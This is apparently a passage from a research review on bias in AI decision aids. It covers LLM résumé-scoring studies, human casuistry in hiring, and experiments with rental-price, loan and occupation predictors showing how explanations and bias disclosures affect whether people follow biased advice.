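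The preference for women extends beyond English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score Japanese résumés from 1 to 10. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name than with a man's. Four of the five models individually showed a significant preference, and Llama 3.3 70B did not. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect.

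Without names, however, a bias can go in the opposite direction. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés listed languages, hobbies, volunteering and club activities, and every version of a résumé had the same qualifications. The models favoured most the résumés whose details suggested a Chinese or white man, while those that suggested an Indian or Malay woman tended to rank near the bottom. When the models scored each résumé separately, the men's versions ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups.

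Perhaps developers have trained their models not to disadvantage people with recognisably female or Black names, sometimes overcorrecting, while the same models still respond to less obvious signals. None of these studies tests that directly, and they also differed in job advertisements, countries and types of task. But an employer cannot assume that the disadvantaged candidate will be a woman, since with some models the misleading sentence about education would be about Ben. Nor can an employer assume that a model that treats names fairly will treat proxy features fairly too.

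### Asking the model for its reasons

Tan and colleagues found that asking models to justify their decisions did not make them fairer on average. They had their 18 models write two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict, then measured the gap between the most and least successful demographic groups on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment. When the models compared two résumés directly, the average gap rose from 0.065 without explanations to 0.072 with them. When they scored résumés one by one, it rose from 0.063 to 0.072.

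These increases are small. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. The experiment therefore shows that asking models for reasons does not reliably reduce their bias, but it does not show that asking makes them more biased. Because it measured the models' decisions, it also does not show whether the reasons would have helped a recruiter notice the bias.

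*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about seven older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them suggested lower pay for her. Asking the models for reasons did not consistently reduce either difference, but it made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt.

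## How people justify biased choices without AI

People give neutral-sounding reasons for choices that depended on gender or race. In several experiments, participants favoured a candidate from one group and then gave more weight to whatever that candidate was good at. An AI's "if only" explanation could give people a ready-made reason of this kind.

### A construction job

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six studies of people justifying biased choices, a behaviour they call casuistry. The studies cover hiring and college admissions, gender and race, and choices that favour either the participants' own group or another group.

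In one study, participants played a manager at a construction company who had to fill a senior job. Two of the five candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. Some participants saw only the candidates' initials. The others saw first names, which showed that one of the two was a man and the other a woman, and the researchers varied which of them had more education. Participants ranked the candidates and wrote down what had mattered most to them.

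| What participants saw | Preferred the candidate with more education | Ranked education above experience |
|---|---|---|
| Initials only | 76% | 48% |
| The man has more education | 75% | 50% |
| The woman has more education | 43% | 22% |

The more educated candidate did no better when presented as a man than when identified only by initials. When the candidate was presented as a woman, support fell by more than 30 points, and far fewer participants considered education the more important qualification.

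Payne and Cameron (2015), in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, summarise the result as participants appealing to education in every condition except the one where the more educated candidate was a woman. This overstates the pattern, since only about half did so in the other two conditions. People's stated criteria matched their choices only loosely even when gender could play no part. When candidates were identified only by initials, at least 28% of participants preferred the more educated candidate without ranking education above experience.

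The last column also doesn't prove that anyone changed their standards. Someone who hires the more experienced candidate will naturally cite experience, so fewer votes for the educated candidate should mean fewer mentions of education.

*Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (2006), by Norton and other colleagues, describes a later experiment on college admissions that avoids this problem because participants did not choose an applicant. Participants read two sample applications, supposedly to familiarise themselves with possible criteria, and then ranked eight criteria by importance. The two applicants had the same total score on the admissions test, but one had better grades and the other had taken more advanced classes. When the Black applicant had the better grades, 77% of participants ranked grades above advanced classes, compared with 63% when the white applicant had the better grades.

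So knowing an applicant's race can shift people's criteria before they have a decision to defend. The shift may have been unconscious, or participants could have deliberately picked criteria that helped one group. Here it favoured Black applicants, so people can do this without hostility towards a minority.

Payne and Cameron report that in later studies, people who had made decisions in this way also remembered the criteria less well.

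### Choosing a police chief

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found the same pattern in *Constructed Criteria*. In the best-known of its three studies, participants evaluated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. The researchers varied which candidate was streetwise and which was well educated, and participants favoured the man either way.

They also adjusted the job requirements to fit him. On an 11-point scale, they rated the importance of education at 8.27 when the man had it and 7.07 when he did not. They rated the importance of being family-oriented and having children at 6.21 when he had those traits and 5.08 when he did not. These differences are large, about one standard deviation for education and slightly less for family. But p-values of .006 and .05 for differences this large imply that each comparison involved only about 30 people, so the true differences could be much smaller.

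Another of the three studies gives better evidence that shifting criteria help to cause discrimination. Participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender did not discriminate. If people used criteria only to justify a choice they had already made, these participants could still have chosen the man and given a weaker justification. Apparently, people discriminated only when they could decide what mattered after learning the applicants' gender. The manager also receives an "if only" explanation after seeing the photographs.

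### Feeling objective

In the police chief task, participants who thought of themselves as more objective showed more bias. This may be because people who trust their own objectivity are more willing to act on whatever comes to mind, including a stereotype.

In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014) adapted the task to age. Each of their 1,590 participants rated one applicant, a man aged either 31 or 54, for a marketing job at a trendy company. Before the rating, some participants answered questions about how objective they were, and others about being occasionally biased. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

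| Questions before the rating | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| About being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| About being occasionally biased | 4.18 | 3.97 |

Only people who had first answered questions about themselves preferred the younger man. The questions about bias may have backfired because only 47% of participants agreed that they could be biased, while 96% agreed at least slightly that they were objective.

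The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than reported. Lindner and colleagues report p = .001 for the interaction, but their F-value of 4.67 corresponds to about p = .009. The questions about objectivity also did not change how objective people thought they were, so it is unclear how the questions affected them.

Half the participants also read a reminder that the law prohibits discrimination by age, among other things. The reminder raised the ratings of both applicants but did not reduce the preference for the younger one. When explaining their choices, though, participants who had read it said that expertise had mattered more and age less. If an employer reminds recruiters of the law and then asks for their reasons, the recruiters could give more acceptable reasons even though their decisions are just as biased.

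### How many people need an excuse?

These older results may not describe today's participants. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, designed a larger replication of the work on how people rationalise gender discrimination. They tested the original theory against three rivals: that people judge candidates according to their expectations of men and women, that people with liberal views are motivated to favour women, and that participants guess the study's purpose. The last two matter for Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment because either could lead people to choose more women regardless of what an AI recommends.

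A newer experiment suggests that people do not need an excuse for most discrimination. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination* (Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues, 2024), 240 people acted as employers and earned money if they hired the candidate who had done better on a logic test. They saw each candidate's gender and whether the candidate had a certificate in general knowledge or word search.

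Employers hired the man in 57% of the pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and in about 58% of the pairs with different certificates. If people discriminated mainly when they could point to a qualification, we would expect a larger gap, because nobody can claim to have chosen on merit when the candidates differ only in gender.

A few people did behave as the theory predicts, although the averages don't show it. About 13% of employers favoured women when qualifications were identical, but as a group these employers favoured men when the certificates differed. Barron and colleagues estimate that between 4% and 8% of all employers, or roughly 10 to 19 people, discriminated against women only when their motive was hard to see, while 25.8% did so openly.

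Employers in this experiment had a financial reason to act on their beliefs, even mistaken ones, and many may have thought that men were better at logic. People who care more about appearing fair than about a small payment might look for excuses more often. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every manager who follows a biased AI is looking for an excuse.

When only one candidate had a certificate, people chose that better-qualified candidate 75% to 85% of the time, whether it was the man or the woman. An excuse probably has the most influence on close decisions.

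### A justification written in advance

In the example of Anna and Ben, Anna has more experience and Ben has more education. A manager working alone who wants to hire Ben can search the scores for something in his favour and find education. The manager then decides that education is what the job needs most and hires Ben, apparently on merit.

Kuhl and Bush's system followed almost the same sequence. It first chose the man and only then searched for a feature on which the woman scored lower. The participant only had to agree that education matters, not search for a reason. In *I read Playboy for the articles*, Chance and Norton give a very similar example of someone excusing a questionable choice by saying they promoted Ashley because she had more experience than Aisha.

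Such a reason is almost always available. If two candidates have the same total but different profiles, each is ahead of the other on at least one feature, so a person, like the program, could have generated a reason for choosing either one.

This also suggests that the explanation adds less than it seems to. Participants given no explanation saw the same scores and could find Ben's advantage in education on their own, as people did in the construction study. The explanation saves people a few seconds of looking. Its effect might be larger when an applicant's strengths are hard to find in a long résumé.

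Another difference is that participants in the older experiments already wanted a particular candidate and changed the criteria to justify their choice, whereas in Kuhl and Bush's experiment the AI supplied the preference. A participant who doesn't want to hire Ben has nothing to justify, and one who prefers Anna can use the same method to reject the advice, by deciding that experience matters most. The theory therefore predicts that explanations will increase acceptance mainly among people who already lean toward the AI's choice, a pattern that the average across all participants could hide.

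The AI also has to justify many recommendations. In the construction study, each participant made only one hiring decision, so nobody could catch them changing their standards. Kuhl and Bush's participants read a series of explanations. Suppose the AI rejects Anna because of her education, then in the next pair rejects a woman because of her references, even though she has more education than her rival. Someone who remembers both explanations can see that the standard changed, but few people will notice if they forget others' criteria as easily as their own.

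The acceptance rates do not clearly show that explanations made biased advice easier to accept, and they would not be enough to test the theory on their own. Researchers could also ask participants after each pair how important each feature was for the job. If the explanations work as justifications, people who read that Anna lacked education should rate education as more important than people who saw the same recommendation without a reason.

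### Blaming the candidate

The "if only" sentence may also affect whom people hold responsible for the rejection. It draws attention to what candidate B lacks and away from how the AI made its choice.

The closest evidence comes from courts, where expert witnesses also tell decision-makers what would have happened under other circumstances. In *How expert witnesses' counterfactuals influence causal and responsibility attributions of mock jurors*, Catellani, Bertolotti and colleagues had lay people acting as jurors read a medical malpractice case and an expert's report, then repeated the study with real judges. The report's "if… then" statements focused on the physician in some versions and on the patient in others. This focus strongly affected whom both groups held responsible, and it also changed how much weight they gave to whether the outcome had been foreseeable.

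If hiring managers react the same way, an explanation that is always about the losing candidate could make the rejection seem like her own doing. The managers might then spend less time wondering whether the AI had treated her fairly.

But an education score is not an action. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026) reviews research on blame and concludes that "if only" thoughts intensify blame when the person could easily have acted differently and made the harm much less likely. Elizabeth Gilbert describes an experiment about a man who knew that the brakes on Sarah's car were faulty before she had an accident. Participants saw him as much less of a cause when he had warned her, almost as if he had never known. The warning had removed the obvious thought, "if only he had told her." No such simple step would have given Anna three more points for education, and she has even less control over what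 her referees write.

Sometimes people's thoughts about what would have happened otherwise do not predict blame. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (2026), participants judged two people, A and B, who had both contributed to a death. They thought the death was less likely to have happened without A than without B, yet they tended to blame B more. The more they thought the death would have happened without A, the less they blamed A, but there was no such relationship for B.

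The same sentence could therefore lead readers to blame Anna or sympathize with her, depending on whether they think she could have improved her score. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that she had dropped out of a course and others that her university had cancelled it.

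## Rental bids with a racially biased price predictor

If people use an AI's explanations as ready-made justifications, explanations should make biased advice more influential. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, found a small effect like this when people bid for rental homes with the help of a price predictor. Their explanations were feature attributions, not counterfactuals, so the experiment cannot show what effect "if only" explanations would have had. The attributions also included the host's race, whereas Kuhl and Bush's explanations never mentioned gender.

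### Bidding for a client

Participants on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk played travel agents booking one-night stays in New York. They saw 21 features of each listing, such as the number of beds, the ratings and the host's race, along with a photograph of a host. The client's budget was $200 for a listing with one bed and $250 for a larger one. Each host had a hidden asking price. Participants who bid at least that much earned half the difference between the budget and their bid, and those who bid less earned nothing.

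Suppose the budget is $200 and the host would accept $120. A bid of $150 earns $25 in the game, a bid of $120 earns $40, and a bid of $119 earns nothing. The best strategy is therefore to predict the asking price and bid no more than necessary. The researchers paid $1 in real money for every $200 earned in the game, so the $120 bid would be worth 20 cents.

The listings and prices came from Airbnb data collected in December 2021. The researchers used face-analysis software to label the hosts' race and checked the labels by hand, which left 3,884 listings. Black hosts asked for $136.50 on average and white hosts for $196.80. Among listings matched on features such as size, neighbourhood and reviews, the averages were $134.60 for Black hosts and $161.80 for white hosts. The matching divided each numerical feature into only two ranges, so part of the remaining gap may reflect differences between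 the homes.

A lower bid for a Black host could therefore be an accurate and profitable prediction. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, by contrast, gender was unrelated to the candidates' scores.

### An ordinary model and a constrained one

Wang and colleagues trained two linear models to predict asking prices. They limited how far the predictions for either racial group could depart from the predictions for all hosts:

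|P(prediction ≥ z, given the host's race) − P(prediction ≥ z)| ≤ ε, for every price z

For the low-bias model, ε was 0.005. If 30% of all predictions were at least $150, between 29.5% and 30.5% of the predictions for Black hosts had to be at least $150. For the high-bias model, ε was 1, which imposes no limit because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The high-bias model is therefore what a company would get if it trained a model on real prices and took no steps to make it fair.

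The explanations used SHAP values to colour the features in each profile. Red marked features that raised the predicted price, blue marked those that lowered it, and darker shades meant larger effects. The researchers checked the ten listings that participants would see with the AI. The colours consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount with the high-bias model, while race made very little difference with the low-bias model.

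A counterfactual would have made the racial gap easier to read. Suppose the model predicts $20 less for a Black host than for a white host with the same home. "If the host had been white, the predicted price would have been $20 higher" gives the whole gap. An attribution measured from the average host splits the gap between the two hosts. About 23% of the hosts in the data were Black, so the attribution for race would be about −$15 for the Black host and +$5 for the white one. Participants saw attributions only as shades, without the dollar amounts.

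The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. A control group never had an AI, and the other four had either the low-bias or the high-bias model, with or without explanations. These four groups made ten bids during a "free trial" of the AI, then ten more alone after the researchers told them the trial had ended.

Each set of ten included two matched listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. After bidding on one of them, participants learned that it was no longer available but that a very similar one nearby had a host of a different race. Their earlier bid stayed on the screen, so anyone who then bid less for the Black host would almost certainly have noticed.

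The researchers analysed data from 459 of the 678 participants. They excluded the rest, almost a third, for failing an attention check or bidding less than $20 on any listing.

### Bids with the AI

To measure fairness, the researchers divided each bid by the client's budget and compared the averages for the two groups of hosts:

disparity = average for Black hosts − average for white hosts

A disparity of −0.036 means that, on a $200 budget, the participant bid $7.20 less for Black hosts. The table gives the median disparities, and each p-value compares a row with the one above it.

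| Condition | Matched listings | All ten listings |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bias AI | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| High-bias AI | −0.032 (p < .001) | −0.082 (p < .001) |
| AI without explanations | 0 | −0.011 |
| AI with explanations | −0.036 (p = .032) | −0.023 (p = .025) |

The control group treated Black and white hosts about equally. People with the high-bias AI bid less for Black hosts, although their bids were less biased than the AI's predictions.

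Explanations made the bids less fair to Black hosts. Across all ten listings, the medians differed by only 0.012, or $2.40 on a $200 budget, whereas the difference between the two models was $15.60. The two results for explanations are also not independent, because the matched listings were among the ten.

The last two rows are hard to interpret because they combine people who used the low-bias model with people who used the high-bias one. If explanations make racial bias seem justified, they should widen the gap with the high-bias model and have little effect with the low-bias one, whose colours gave people almost no reason to think about race. Wang and colleagues do not report such an interaction, and found no significant difference between the high-bias AI with explanations and the same AI without them. On the matched listings, only the high-bias group with explanations differed significantly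 from the low-bias groups, which is only weak evidence that explanations strengthened the racial bias.

Wang and colleagues had thought that explanations might expose the bias. They suggest that participants instead took the bias for a hidden pattern in the data. The bonus gave participants a reason to do so, since race did help predict the asking price. Some may have recognised the bias and used it anyway.

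### How far the AI moved each bid

The researchers also examined whether people followed the AI more readily for one group of hosts than for the other. They adapted a measure from Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, who studied how people use risk scores for defendants and loan applicants:

AI influence = (participant's bid − control group's average bid) / (AI's prediction − control group's average bid)

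Suppose the control group bids $150 on average for a listing, and the AI predicts $110. If a participant sees the prediction and still bids $150, the AI's influence is 0. A bid of $130, halfway to the prediction, gives 0.5, and a bid of $110 gives 1.

The measure becomes unstable when the AI and the control group nearly agree. If the AI had predicted $149, a bid of $130 would give an influence of 20. Green and Chen left out cases where the two differed by less than five percentage points. Wang and colleagues don't describe such an exclusion, but their tests used ranks, so extreme values matter less.

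They then subtracted the average influence for white hosts from the average for Black hosts. They did this separately for listings where the AI's prediction was below the control group's average and listings where it was above, because following the AI hurts the host in the first case and helps in the second.

When the prediction was lower, the median difference was 0 without explanations and 0.045 with them (p = .061). A difference of 0.045 could mean, for example, that a participant went 50% of the way down to the AI's price for a white host and 54.5% for a Black host. If the AI's price was $40 below the control group's, the Black host would lose an extra $1.80. The result is only marginal, and each participant's figure is based on very few listings, since only five of the ten had Black hosts. But it is consistent with the less fair bids.

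The effect of the AI's bias was clearer. When the prediction was lower, the median difference rose from −0.004 with the low-bias model to 0.092 with the high-bias one (p < .001). When the prediction was higher, people with the low-bias model raised their bids more readily for Black hosts (0.166), but this advantage disappeared with the high-bias model (0, p = .035). These comparisons are harder to interpret than the one for explanations. Adding colours did not change any prediction, whereas the two models made different predictions, so different listings could fall above and below the control group's average.

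People can also respond to an AI's predictions in a racially biased way when the AI does not use race. Green and Chen's model for defendants excluded race, but participants saw each defendant's race, and their responses to the risk scores were racially biased in every condition. One condition included explanations, which could not have listed race as a reason.

### After the free trial

Once participants bid without the AI, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in disparity among the five groups, either on the matched listings or on all ten. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) incorrectly says that, in this experiment, explanations led to less fair decisions even after participants lost access to the predictions and explanations. That effect appeared only while participants had access to them.

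Because it had a control group, this experiment could estimate the skilling effect, which Kuhl and Bush's experiment could not. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with this kind of change in people's behaviour over repeated use.

Still, the rental experiment may have missed a modest carry-over. With the AI, everyone bid on the same ten listings. Afterwards, each person received a random selection from a larger pool. One participant might see unusually attractive homes with white hosts and another the opposite, which adds noise to the disparities. In the second tissue experiment by Vicente and Matute, roughly half of the AI's effect persisted. Half of the high-bias disparity on the matched listings would be only about $3 on a $200 budget, which the noise could hide.

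### Why the hiring experiment found carry-over

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can be isolated.

| | Hiring experiment | Rental experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choose one of two candidates | Bid on one listing |
| Explanation | A counterfactual about a score, never about gender | Colours for the features, including race |
| Source of the bias | A rule that always chose the favoured gender | Real prices |
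| Direction of the bias | Towards men or towards women | Against Black hosts, strong or very weak |
| Decisions with the AI | 20, of which 14 were between a man and a woman | 10, of which 5 concerned Black hosts |
| Pay | Fixed at £4.50 | $2 plus a bonus for successful low bids |
| Feedback | None described | Only at the very end |
| Decisions before the AI | 20 | None |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |
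| Data on carry-over | 130 people, mostly with one or two tied pairs per phase | 459 people, ten bids each |

One of two reasons Wang and colleagues give for the absence of carry-over is that participants received no immediate feedback and could not tell whether the AI's patterns were any good. But Kuhl and Bush describe no feedback either, and neither do Vicente and Matute for the main part of their task, so a lack of feedback is not enough to prevent carry-over, though it may matter more when mistakes cost money. A participant acting as a travel agent loses the bonus by copying a false pattern and bidding too low, while one acting as a hiring manager loses nothing by preferring men.

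The other reason is that ten bids may be too few to learn from. This is plausible because people in the second tissue experiment made more of the AI's errors in the later misleading samples than in the earlier ones, so the AI's influence was still growing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* also cites a case study in which clinicians seem to have unintentionally adopted an AI model's criteria after repeatedly seeing its predictions. However, only ten of the 40 or 60 samples that people classified with the AI in the tissue experiments were misleading, so the experiments differ less in the number of biased cases than in the total number of cases.

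The hiring AI's simple preference for one gender was also easier to learn than the rental AI's prices, which depended on many features. That could be why people without explanations did not absorb the racial bias. It is a less convincing reason for the lack of carry-over among people with explanations, who could see the effect of race shown in colour.

The rental experiment may also have made people more careful about race. Before they bid alone, all participants had read that one host was "of a different race" from the previous one. Many could have guessed what the researchers were studying and deliberately bid equally. By contrast, very few of Kuhl and Bush's participants guessed the purpose of the hiring experiment.

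The studies also made different comparisons. Kuhl and Bush compared two opposite biases, so if each had moved people five percentage points in its own direction, the groups would have ended up ten points apart. Wang and colleagues compared a strong bias with a very weak one and with no AI, so the same amount of learning would have produced about half that gap.

The two experiments may not conflict for people who saw no explanations, because the hiring data do not firmly establish that these people adopted the bias. If they did not, advice without explanations left no lasting bias in either experiment. The results would then differ only for people who saw explanations, who read that a candidate needed more education in the hiring experiment and saw that a host's race had lowered the price in the rental experiment.

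## Loan and occupation decisions when the explanation shows or hides gender

Two other experiments varied whether the explanation revealed the AI's use of gender, one with loan applications and the other with short biographies. In both, people were more critical of a biased AI when the explanation showed that it used gender. But in the loan experiment their decisions did not become fairer, and in the biography experiment they did not get better at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Both experiments used feature attributions, so only some of their results apply to "if only" explanations.

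### Gender or a college

Goyal and colleagues asked 350 people to predict, with the help of an AI, whether loan applicants from the lending website Prosper would repay on time. Every profile listed the loan's size and purpose, the applicant's job, employment status and home state, and either their gender or the college they had attended.

Lenders in the United States may not consider gender, so the Prosper data did not include it. Goyal and colleagues assigned each past borrower a gender, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time, and a college to match. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, but some were women's colleges and others were mixed. The college could therefore act as a proxy for gender, as it has in real systems. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a résumé-screening tool at Amazon, since abandoned, that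 marked down graduates of women's colleges.

Participants judged five female and five male loan applicants. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was two thirds of its rate for men. Some participants saw only these predictions. Others also saw a bar for each listed feature showing how much it had counted for or against the applicant.

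After the ten decisions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the AI was fair across genders. They also ticked their reasons for disagreeing with the AI, and one option was unfairness to applicants of a different gender. The table shows the effect of adding explanations, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects. Approving an applicant means predicting that they will repay on time.

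| Effect of explanations on | Profiles with gender | Profiles with a college |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating of the AI | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women approved | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men approved | −4 points | 0 points |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

When the bars showed gender counting against women, many people recognised that the AI was unfair, yet they approved fewer women than people who saw no bars. The approval rate was 13 points lower, or about two fewer women approved out of every 15. When the bars showed a college counting against an applicant, people did not find the AI less fair, and they also approved fewer women. This drop was smaller, but the college explanations may have been just as persuasive, because some of the women had attended mixed colleges, which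 counted in their favour.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the AI's unfair predictions, and participants' comments fit this idea. Without bars, people relied on their own impressions of a college, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With bars, they tended to adopt the model's assessment. One wrote of a women's college graduate that "the applicant didn't go to a good college", while others praised the mixed colleges. People in the police chief experiment also changed their criteria, but they did so to suit the man they favoured, whereas here the AI supplied both the preference and the criterion.

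Other participants simply weighed the bars against each other. Suppose the bars in an applicant's favour add up to 5 and those against her add up to 6, of which gender accounts for 4. Someone who counts every bar would expect her to pay late, but without gender the total is 5 − 2 = 3 in her favour. One participant agreed that a woman would be late because she had "more negatives than positives", although the reverse would have been true without the gender bar.

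The contrast between ratings and decisions may be a little exaggerated. Participants rated the AI's fairness only after making all ten decisions, and some may not have thought about gender until the question mentioned it. The researchers also counted a neutral answer as agreement with the AI, so a participant who chose "neutral" to protest the AI penalising a woman was counted as rejecting her.

The explanations also appeared to make people more accurate, by four percentage points with gender and two with colleges. This is less impressive than it sounds. Because the genders were invented, the researchers had to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying:

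P(repays | details, gender) ∝ P(repays | gender) × P(repays | details) / P(repays)

Suppose half of all borrowers repay on time, and an applicant's other details suggest a 55% chance of doing so. The formula lowers this to 45% for a woman and raises it to 65% for a man. Rejecting the woman then counts as the more accurate decision. As in the rental experiment, the bias matched a real pattern in the data, so people who accepted it scored better.

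### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten decisions, everyone read a disclosure of the model's bias. It included a rule from US discrimination law that a disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. It also gave the AI's ratio for the ten applicants they had just seen, which was about 65%.

About half of the people whose profiles listed colleges also received a chart disclosing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest read only a general warning that an AI can discriminate through features that look neutral, with the example of a hiring system that uses postcodes linked to race.

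Participants then judged ten new applicants. The table compares these decisions with their first ten.

| Profiles listed | Disclosed | Explanations | Fairness rating | Women approved | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Bias | No | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Gender | Bias | Yes | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| College | Bias | No | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| College | Bias | Yes | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
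| College | Bias and link | No | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| College | Bias and link | Yes | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

The clearest improvement came when people had explanations and learned both that the model was biased and which colleges were linked to women. They rated the AI as less fair and treated women and men more equally. People given the same two disclosures without explanations also rated the AI as less fair, but their decisions did not change significantly. When the profile included gender, people who had seen the explanation bars already considered the AI unfair, so the disclosure barely raised their awareness of the bias, but they approved more women afterwards.

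These gains came after the explanations had made people's decisions less fair, so Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both explanations and disclosures with people who had neither. The ratio of women's to men's approvals differed by only 0.01 in the gender condition and by 0.03 in the college condition with both disclosures, and neither difference was significant. Fairness ratings were still much lower among people who had both. The disclosures mostly reversed the harm from the explanations, so a lender that uses neither has no clear reason to expect fairer decisions from adding both.

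It is also uncertain whether disclosures work better with explanations. In the conditions with colleges and both disclosures, the ratio improved by 0.16 when participants saw explanations and by 0.06 when they didn't. A rough calculation from the standard errors gives p ≈ .11 for the difference between these gains. Every participant also read at least one disclosure before judging the second ten applicants, so practice or the earlier survey question about gender could have produced part of every change in the table.

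Participants' comments suggest why awareness did not always help. Some forgot which colleges were mixed. One thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the bars whether the AI had discriminated. Another knowingly accepted the bias and wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". Showing a measure of bias next to every recommendation, as Daish and colleagues did, could at least prevent the forgetting.

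People who trusted AI more before the task were more likely to consider the college model fair, but prior trust made no significant difference to ratings of the gender model. This may be because a bar labelled "gender" is obvious enough to trouble even people who trust AI, whereas only sceptics question the use of a college.

### Professors and teachers

In the loan experiment, treating women and men equally made decisions somewhat less accurate. An AI whose biased answers are plainly wrong is a better test of whether people can correct bias, because correcting its mistakes makes decisions both fairer and more accurate.

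In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) showed 600 people 14 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI suggested an answer for each biography, and participants earned five pence for each correct decision. The AI was right about eight biographies and wrong about six. All six mistakes followed the gender stereotype, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

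One group saw no explanations. A second group saw highlighted words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". A third group saw highlighted gendered words. Many were obviously gendered, such as "husband" and "wife", but the list also included words like "dance" and "engineering", which are only more common in one gender's biographies.

Schoeffer and colleagues trained one model on 543 task-relevant words and another on 214 gendered words, so the highlighting showed words each model actually used. Because they used only biographies for which the two models gave the same answer, every group received the same recommendations, including the same mistakes.

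People nonetheless judged the two models differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw task-relevant words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 on average, and those who saw gendered words rated it at 2.54. Those who saw gendered words also overrode the AI more often (p = .005), by 4.5 percentage points according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga.

The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with task-relevant words and 58.0% with gendered words. These differences were not significant. People who saw gendered words overrode significantly more of the AI's correct answers than people who had no explanations (p = .012). All three groups overrode wrong answers more often than right ones, but neither kind of explanation improved the ratio.

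This is understandable, because highlighted words show what the model relied on, not whether its answer is wrong. A woman may well be a teacher even if the model predicted it from the word "she". To find the mistakes, participants needed to look for evidence about the person's work, and knowing that the model used gendered words gave them none.

Distrusting the second model would have made sense outside the experiment, because it was less accurate on biographies in general. It scored 0.77 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, while the model with task-relevant words scored 0.87. But the two models performed equally well on the 14 cases selected for the experiment, so distrusting the second one could not help participants.

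### Fairer results without better judgement

The gendered words did make decisions fairer by one measure. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of male professors. This gap of about 19 percentage points shrank to 9.7 when participants saw gendered words.

A gap can shrink even if nobody gets better at finding mistakes. Suppose there are ten professors and ten teachers of each gender, and an AI labels every woman a teacher and every man a professor. It is right about half the people. A user who considers this sexist tosses a coin for each woman and labels her a professor if it lands heads.

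| | AI alone | AI with coin tosses for women |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors mistaken for teachers | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Women teachers mistaken for professors | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Male professors mistaken for teachers | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Male teachers mistaken for professors | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The gap between women and men falls from 100 to 50 percentage points among professors and among teachers. Accuracy stays the same because, for every woman professor the coin flip now labels correctly, it mislabels a woman teacher.

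Participants did better than chance, but gendered words in the explanations shifted their mistakes between genders without making them more accurate. They mistook fewer female professors for teachers and more male professors for teachers, though both shifts were only marginally significant. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the labels are used. If an employer uses them to decide who sees an advertisement for a professorship, sharing the mistakes more equally has some value, but more male professors miss the advertisement and the employer gains no accuracy.

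Noticing a bias, overriding the AI and correcting its mistakes can each change without the others. People who saw the gender bars in the loan experiment noticed the bias but still approved fewer women. After the bias disclosure, they approved more women, although their opinion of the AI's fairness hardly changed. People who saw gendered words objected to the model and overrode it more often, but were no better at finding its mistakes.

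An employer checking whether human oversight works could be misled by measuring only recruiters' awareness of bias or only how often they override the AI. Recruiters who show in a survey that they are well aware of a bias might still follow it. The number of overrides might look reassuring even if half of them replaced good recommendations with bad ones.

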